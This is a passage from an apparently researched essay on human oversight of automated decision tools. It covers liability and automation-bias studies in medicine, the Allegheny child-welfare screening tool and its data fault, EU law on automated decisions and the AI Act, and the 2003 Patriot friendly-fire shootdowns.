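| Larger | Larger (followed) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Larger | Standard (rejected) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 sample, the doctor was rated about 1.2 points higher for giving the dose the program recommended, whether or not it was the standard dose. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.7 points. Contrary to what Price and his colleagues had predicted, rejecting unusual advice and giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor.

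By 2023 the program's backing raised the American public's ratings by only about 0.4 points. Tacconelli and colleagues treat their result as a replication because the overall pattern is the same, although the effect is about a third as large. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. The German doctors were the most accepting of unusual treatment. They rated a larger dose recommended by the program as highly as the standard dose.

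Hindsight probably explains some of these ratings. The patient was harmed in every case, so the program was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Real jurors would also know the outcome, but they would hear experts from both sides and discuss the case.

The usual accusation against radiologists is that they missed something visible on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had overlooked an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the description mentioned no AI, 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50 per cent when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters when the system had found it.

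The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the difference came from what the AI had done. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think AI is always right. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the AI is wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleeding and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

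A later experiment by some of the same researchers varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought the care inadequate when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand, although the extra reading made no difference to the patient. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether reading twice would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

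These results give radiologists a reason to agree with a flag they believe is false. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that the radiologist's caution then causes the patient anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Besides fear of a lawsuit, doctors may defer to a program because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that this bias occurs in medical diagnosis and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no prompt.

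The idea comes from aviation. In a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots using an automated checklist were instructed to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment, a 2023 mammogram study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

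Two trials among doctors in Pakistan tested whether training protects them against chatbots' mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the earlier one, which ran from June to August 2025. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to error-free answers and half to answers in which they had planted serious mistakes. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

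The doctors given error-free AI answers scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored about 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The second group's leading diagnosis was also correct less often, by 18.3 points. The newsletter attributes the drop to using AI, but both groups could use it, and no group worked without AI advice. The trial measured how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than with right advice.

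In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce doctors' over-reliance on AI advice. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from ratings given by three other language models. This second group reasoned significantly better. However, the traffic light is also automated advice, so doctors could come to rely on it too much as well.

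The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved unaided. The harder the advice was to check, the more people deferred to it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice, although designers had hoped explanations would help.

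A program can also withhold its prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians then make fewer mistakes overall but miss more cases. They may be taking the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong, which would be an error of omission.

Planted errors were common in these trials, appearing in as many as half the cases in the 2026 trial. A program that is wrong once in a hundred cases would do less total damage. But doctors who had seen it be right 99 times might be even less likely to catch the one mistake, so the trials do not show how often doctors would miss errors in ordinary practice.

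### Carelessness and deference

Doctors can follow the system's wrong advice without looking at the evidence against it, or even after looking at it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias, and argue that they are different moral failings.

Weak bias is a kind of negligence. The doctor could have checked the evidence and had a duty to do so, but did not. The duty covers only evidence that a competent person could recognise with reasonable effort. If the hospital allows only ten seconds per scan, whoever set the workload is at fault.

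Strong bias is harder to explain. Suppose a program classifies a nodule in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist notices the nodule's spiky edges and the patient's long history of smoking, both well-known warning signs, and concludes that it is probably not benign. The radiologist discharges the patient anyway. They were not careless, since they looked at everything, but they trusted the program's judgement over their own simply because it came from the program.

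Jovchevski and colleagues object to this deference partly because the radiologist no longer acts on their own beliefs. They concede that this argument works best for a confident doctor. An unsure doctor may sincerely believe that the program is the better judge, and would lose autonomy only if they kept trusting it as its mistakes accumulated. The workplace can also make doctors less willing to use their own judgment, for instance by requiring a long written justification only when they disagree with the program.

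Their other objection is that a doctor who makes a grave decision owes the patient reasons that bear on the case, such as the shape of the nodule. "The program is usually right" is a reason to trust the program, but it doesn't address what the doctor saw. They consider the mistake more troubling than the same mistake by a fully automatic system, because the hospital kept a human in the process to exercise judgement.

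This second objection is less convincing if the program is better. A patient whose doctor is wrong in nine disagreements out of ten has good reason to want that doctor to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot check. They also argue that trust is excessive only when it doesn't match the system's actual reliability, however unsure the doctor feels. That seems right, but establishing such a mismatch takes a record of many disagreements, not a single bad outcome.

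In a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 specialists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they dropped their own assessment and adopted the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, a result the specialists could not have known in advance. Time pressure did not make harmful deference more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that findings on time pressure differ between tasks.

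Doctors may follow a system's advice even when they think it is wrong, because disagreeing carries a professional or legal risk. An American system called NarxCare advises on prescribing drugs that patients may abuse, and doctors who go beyond its recommendations risk being classed as overprescribers, which could endanger their licences. Radiologists who agree with a flag to avoid a lawsuit are in a similar position, and training them to be more sceptical would not help.

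The remedies for genuine automation bias depend on its kind. In experiments, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people checked more carefully if they had to account for their overall accuracy. For strong bias, Jovchevski and colleagues favour "reflection machines", which question users about their reasoning, and "defeaters", which warn that a particular output may be unreliable. Qazi and colleagues' traffic light works much like a defeater.

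### Doctors who reject correct advice

Doctors can also harm patients by discounting a program that outperforms them. Psychologists call this tendency algorithm aversion, and it often appears after people have seen the program make a mistake.

Several trials suggest that doctors fail to use good advice from AI. *AI Consilium* reports that in a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. They would have been better if they had kept all of the AI's correct answers and corrected some of its wrong ones. But the doctors may also have asked the AI poor questions, so these results do not prove that they were averse to its advice.

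*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians relied on wrong answers far more often than they showed aversion to correct ones. The physicians ranked answers by how willing they were to rely on them. For one AI system, the rate of over-reliance on wrong answers was 23.9 per cent, and the rate of aversion to correct ones was 4.6 per cent, or five cases. But "aversion" only meant ranking a correct answer below first place, and ranking answers is easier than treating a patient.

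Whether a study finds that doctors trust a diagnostic program too much or too little depends partly on its design. Planting errors in the program's output gives doctors more chances to accept wrong advice, while if the program is very accurate, most of the mistakes they can make involve rejecting correct advice. A hospital that tries to reduce one kind of mistake may also cause the other, since a warning that makes doctors doubt the program will sometimes make them doubt it when it is right.

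### Measuring the human's share of a decision

A doctor who always makes the final decision may still contribute almost nothing to it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring the human's contribution by how uncertain the human's action remains once the machine's output is known. The human's share ranges from 0, when the output perfectly predicts the action, to 1, when the output doesn't help predict it at all.

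The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. Let *X* be the doctor's decision and *Y* the program's classification. The entropy of *X* is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible decision. A yes-or-no decision that splits evenly has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always comes out the same has an entropy of 0. The human share is

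*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

Here *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the doctor's decision that remains when *Y* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *Y* together.

Suppose the doctor and the program each call half of all scans abnormal, so *H*(*X*) and *H*(*Y*) are both 1 bit. If they agree on 95 per cent of scans, equally often on normal and abnormal ones, the four combinations have probabilities of 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, and the joint entropy is about 1.29 bits. Subtracting 1 leaves a human share of 0.29. If they agree on only 70 per cent, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, the joint entropy is about 1.88 bits and the share is 0.88.

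| Agreement between doctor and program | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The share does not fall in proportion to disagreement. Even when the doctor agrees with the program 70 per cent of the time, an observer who knows the program's output is quite unsure what the doctor will do.

Douer and Meyer present this as a measure of causal responsibility, averaged over many decisions. It does not change the doctor's duties or legal liability, and they want to expose cases in which those duties far exceed the doctor's influence. The model assumes that the doctor and the program behave consistently over time, and it does not account for how long a decision takes.

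It also predicts how much a rational person should contribute to the decision. The person's share falls as the machine gets better at telling the two categories apart, and rises as the person does. The calculated share drops below 20 per cent once the machine scores more than twice as high as the person on a standard scale of detection ability. If the machine's balance of errors is very different from the one the person would choose, for example because it raises far more false alarms than the person would accept, the person should rely on it less, even if it is much better at telling the categories apart.

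### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw rectangles of varying height and had to reject those from a batch of taller, defective items. The two batches overlapped in height, so the students could not be certain. A red or green signal showed how a program had classified each item.

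The researchers made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap. Every student worked with a weak program, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 per cent. The students then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student and program | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak program | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
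| Weak student, strong program | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong student, weak program | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong program | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were close except when a weak student used a strong program. These students should have left almost the whole decision to the program, but they overestimated themselves and kept nearly half of it. Because they rejected correct advice, the larger human share made their results worse than if they had followed the signal.

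A second experiment with 30 weak students found the same excess, with the students' share measured at 43 per cent against a predicted 12. The students also used an equally able program that raised many more false alarms, so only about half its red signals were correct. With that program, their share rose to 85 per cent, against a predicted 73.

The students sensed fairly accurately when they were contributing more or less, though their ratings depended more on how good they thought the program was than on what they had actually done. These ratings measured reliance on the program and are weak evidence about guilt. The students also rated whether a person using the program would remain responsible for the classification. In the first experiment, their average answers stayed above the midpoint of the scale even with the strong program. They apparently thought a person could contribute little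 and still be responsible.

### A careful doctor who always agrees

Suppose two doctors use the same program for a month. One examines every scan and forms an opinion before looking at the program's result, while the other approves each result without opening the scan. If the program makes no mistakes that month and both doctors agree with it every time, the ResQu measure assigns each of them a responsibility share of 0.

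This is correct for that month's decisions, because neither doctor changed any of them, but the careful doctor would have caught a mistake and the other would not. Over a longer period, the difference would show only slightly. If the program is wrong once in a hundred scans and the careful doctor catches every error, the doctor and the program agree on 99 per cent of scans and the doctor's share is only 0.08. A doctor who ignored both the scan and the program and tossed a coin would have a share of 1. The measure counts unpredictable departures from the program as a human contribution, whether or not they help the patient. A doctor who always does the opposite of what the program recommends gets 0, because that doctor is perfectly predictable.

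An older measure, which Douer and Meyer also discuss, sets a person's responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's own action made the difference. Since the doctor has the final say, the doctor's action always makes the difference, so *N* is 0 and both doctors are fully responsible for every decision. This fits the doctor's legal position better, but it does not distinguish the careful doctor from the careless one either.

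The mock jurors were more forgiving of the radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag, although the decision and the injury were the same. Negligence also depends on how the doctor behaved, which can't be shown by counting how often the doctor and the program agree. A hospital could learn how much its doctors rely on the program by recording each doctor's opinion before displaying the program's, or by slipping in scans on which the program is known to be wrong. Both methods take up some of the time the program was supposed to save.

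## Public decisions: officials who may overrule a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong risk scores for the child-welfare staff who decide which families to investigate. These staff may overrule the score, so the fault accidentally tested whether they would notice the errors, much as planted errors can test doctors. Laws in Europe and elsewhere rely on officials like them to catch a machine's mistakes.

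### How the screening tool works

When somebody reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, the screener and a supervisor choose whether to investigate. The intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, according to the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

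Since August 2016, screeners have run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before deciding. It draws on county records about everyone named in the report, including earlier child-welfare reports, court cases and time in jail. It estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20. If a household has several children, the screener sees only the highest score. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the family again. The county dropped that part because repeated reports may have little to do with serious abuse.

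The score therefore predicts what the authorities will do, which is not quite the same as whether a parent will harm a child. It also sets a default for some families:

| Score and children's ages | What the screener sees | Default | Departing from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with a child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" and no number | Investigate | A supervisor must approve |
| 1–12, with every child aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol" and no number | Do not investigate | No supervisor's approval needed |
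| Any other combination | The score | None | Does not apply |

Allegheny County's current page on its system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as a support for professional judgement, not a replacement. The investigator who visits the family is not supposed to see the tool's score.

### What staff did with the wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 reports from the tool's first seventeen months. During that time, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could miss facts such as a family's earlier contact with the county. The researchers recalculated each score from the corrected data and compared it with the one the screener had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

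At the time, a score of 18 or more for predicted removal triggered a "mandatory" investigation. Despite the name, a supervisor could waive it. Staff investigated about 45 per cent of all the reports on which they had a choice, the same share as before the tool arrived. The rates differed according to the score on the screen and whether it was correct:

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Flagged as mandatory, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
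| Flagged as mandatory only because of an error | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

Screeners overrode a third of all mandatory flags and 43 per cent of the wrong ones, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They did better when the score was too low. Families who should have had a mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even one more than twelve points too low. The investigators' findings support the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

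Still, most of the wrong flags led to an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a correct score of 17 also indicates risk. The study compares staff decisions with the score the tool should have displayed, which only estimates the danger to a child.

Staff could depart from a score without realising it was wrong. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's database, where the information was correct. A screener who read about three earlier reports might send an investigator regardless of the score. This is good evidence that people can correct a machine when they have another source of information and time to use it, but much weaker evidence that they can correct mistakes in the records, because the screener and the tool use the same records.

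De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. New recruits may never acquire the same skill, a concern Bainbridge raised about plant operators. The kind of task may also matter, because most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, while people asked to predict the future more often distrust a program's advice. That could explain why the screeners were better at resisting wrong scores than Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were at resisting wrong mammogram readings.

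Overruling individual scores also left the fault in place. The tool displayed none of its inputs, so a screener who disagreed with a score had no particular reason to suspect a broken query. The researchers think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault but might also have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

### What later studies found

Staff continued to disagree with the tool. They followed 61 per cent of its automatic flags between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). But the county's 2024 review also reports less reassuring findings from interviews by Kawakami and colleagues. Screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some ran it again with slightly different details to find out. Some felt pressured to follow the score,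 or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

The main dispute has been about race. In a 2023 analysis, recorded as *Incident 502* in the AI Incident Database, the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. Other researchers have asked whether people or the tool contribute more to the inequality.

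*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the staff's decisions with those the score alone would have produced. Following the score alone would have meant investigating 67.9 per cent of the Black children and 50.0 per cent of the white children. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of about 7 percentage points instead of 18. In the original analysis the tool was more accurate than the staff by 4.5 points, but with corrected data from the county the staff were more accurate by 2. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

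Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) instead compared staff decisions with and without the tool in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, using nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. With the tool, staff also missed fewer children whom a court later removed from home, and carried out fewer investigations that confirmed no allegation.

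The two findings are compatible because the score alone is more unequal than the staff's decisions, but those decisions became somewhat less unequal once the staff had the score. The size of the improvement is less certain. In Stapleton's corrected data, which cover fewer years and count children instead of reports, the gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool and still work with the county.

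In their results, the gap narrowed most among the highest-scoring families, where staff need a supervisor's approval to depart from the default. Restricting the screeners' discretion seems to have done more for equal treatment than informing them did. But information alone may also help. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment with a similar score, found that access to the score reduced racial disparities among low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4 per cent of the children in that agency's system were Black, so the result may not carry over to Pittsburgh.

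### The Hackneys' lawsuit

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, took their baby to a doctor because she would not take her bottle. A medical professional reported them, and a foster family later received custody of the child. The couple sued in 2024, alleging discrimination. WPXI (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed against the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors.

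According to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, the family's lawyers say a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county says caseworkers never see the score. If the lawyers are right, the score influenced the case beyond the one decision the county adopted it for, at a stage where nobody had the job of checking it. No court has yet decided what happened.

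The tool's developers are not defendants, which follows from the county's position that its staff make every decision. So the people who may be held responsible for a removal include caseworkers who, by the county's account, had no part in using the tool.

### When a score counts as the decision

European law has had to settle how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human review of the decision and contest it.

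Regulators in Britain and the EU have said that an organisation cannot get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces, because this does not count as human involvement. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's highest court went further and looked at the score itself.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It described the method in general terms but kept the details secret. In the proceedings that followed, SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it, because the bank had made the decision about the loan.

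In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on a finding that, in practice, a poor score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". The court also wanted to close a gap in the law. A person subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about its logic. The bank could not supply that information because it did not know how SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, had calculated it. SCHUFA would not have had to supply it if the bank alone had made a decision.

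Under the ruling, responsibility depends on actual influence over the decision, regardless of who formally signs the refusal. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the customer hasn't objected. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the exceptions before it produces the score.

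The GDPR does not apply in Pennsylvania. If it did, the Allegheny score would probably not count as the decision, because staff overruled more than a third of its flags. But the court set no percentage, and a tool that officials followed nine times in ten would be harder to classify.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 22 mostly asks whether a human took part. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is about whether that human is able to do the job. It applies to "high-risk" systems, whose makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

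- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The organisation that uses the system must give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

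The Allegheny screeners could disregard a score, but Kawakami's interviews suggest that they would have struggled to meet the requirement to understand the system. The power to stop the system also matters, even when the software only displays a number. Screeners who each see a few families a day can correct individual scores, but somebody has to compare many cases to recognise that a query has failed across thousands of reports, and that person needs the authority to switch the tool off.

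Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That list includes credit scoring and decisions on public benefits but does not name child-welfare screening. Systems built into products such as machinery have until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines that companies needed.

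### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these policies can do more harm than good. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required oversight to be "meaningful". In his view, all three approaches rely on people to provide a kind of oversight that most research suggests they cannot provide.

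Some officials defer too much to automated advice. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Others depart from the advice in harmful ways. American judges often overrule a recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and several studies found them harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score. The usual remedies do not work reliably. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Bainbridge objected to making people check a machine that outperforms them, and Green extends that objection to officials.

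If oversight does not work, he argues, requiring it makes matters worse, because it reassures the public about tools that the agency should have repaired or rejected. It also shifts blame onto the officials who use those tools. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen to buy the software. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the law helps to create it by naming the front-line official as the safeguard.

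The Allegheny study is the best evidence against the claim that people cannot perform the role. Green mentions it only briefly, as an exception, but it deserves more weight because its subjects were trained staff making real decisions, whereas many of the experiments he cites used volunteers and invented cases. But the exception depended on staff having separate access to the facts, experience from before the tool, and a routine for overriding it. A law cannot create these conditions just by requiring a human to be involved. Even with them, more than half of the wrong flags led to an investigation. The later finding that disparities fell most where staff had least freedom also supports Green's doubts about discretion.

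His argument about legitimacy holds even if the screeners are good at their job. In 2019 the county cited its workers' use of discretion as a reason to expect "few, if any, unintended adverse effects". A screener can decide that a score is wrong for one family, but has no say in whether the county should score families from their jail and court records at all.

### Review before adoption

Green would have the agency answer that question before it uses a tool. The agency would have to explain in writing why the tool suits the decision, and give evidence that staff can oversee the tool and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. He models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

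| | Article 14 | Green's review |
|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | Can the overseer understand, disregard and stop the system? | Should the agency use it, and do its staff decide better with it? |
| **Evidence about overseers** | No set test of how often they catch errors | Experiments with people using the tool, then monitoring |
| **Who has to justify the system** | Mainly its maker | The agency's leaders |
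| **Who approves its use** | No public body, in most cases | The public or an elected body |

Green was writing about the 2021 draft of the AI Act. The version adopted in 2024 also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to report the result to a regulator. This is closer to his proposal, but it does not require a vote or a trial with the staff who will use the system. The two approaches could work together, with a review before adoption to keep an agency from buying a tool it should not use, and an override for when a tool that passed review gets a particular family's score wrong.

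Testing in advance also has limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to experiment by giving screeners false scores about real children, and that staff may behave differently when the calls are invented. Allegheny County commissioned an ethical review and consulted the community before it introduced the tool, but the most informative evidence about the tool's overseers came from an accidental fault, and became public because the county disclosed it.

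Rejecting a tool also has a drawback, because staff continue to decide the old way. Before 2016, according to Allegheny County DHS, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those figures rely on the tool's own measure of risk, so they are somewhat biased in its favor. A council voting on the tool would still have to compare the tool's mistakes with those staff were already making.

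## Weapons: human control and the argument that no one would be responsible

The screeners in Allegheny County could check a wrong score against the caller's account and the family's records. The soldiers who operated Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, had much less information to check it against during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first two weeks of the war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the better-documented case, the Patriot crew had about a minute to object and could see little beyond what the system displayed.

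### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot missile battery's radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

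Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an older American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first instructions told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles move too fast for a person to handle each step of an interception. The Army left the war confident in the automatic mode. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against trusting it too much, but he could not persuade the people who designed the system and its training.

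### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. As the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile killed the Tornado's two airmen instantly.

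The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and because it did not reply to the identification signal. The criteria for such missiles were very broad, to cover the many types available around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

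The Tornado probably failed to respond because its IFF equipment had lost power, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Ground staff had tested the encrypted signal before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the flight. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely.

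The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, concentrating on how to recognise generic threats instead of false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

The crew also could not easily check with anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its usual links, not that the computer chose its own goals. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

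The board listed eight contributory factors:

- the criteria for classifying missiles;
- the rules on firing at them;
- the crew's training and firing doctrine;
- the battery's isolation;
- its IFF procedures;
- the Tornado's faulty IFF equipment;
- the routing of aircraft, which took no account of where the Patriot batteries were;
- misleading instructions for flying without IFF.

The board did not find that the Patriot crew had broken a rule. US Central Command conducted its own investigation and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

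### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. By Hawley's account, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This added a human step, but it also changed what an ordinary preparatory order would do:

| Setting | If nobody acts | What launches a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing happens | An operator authorises the launch |
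| Automatic, launchers ready | A missile launches | The computer classifies a target as hostile |
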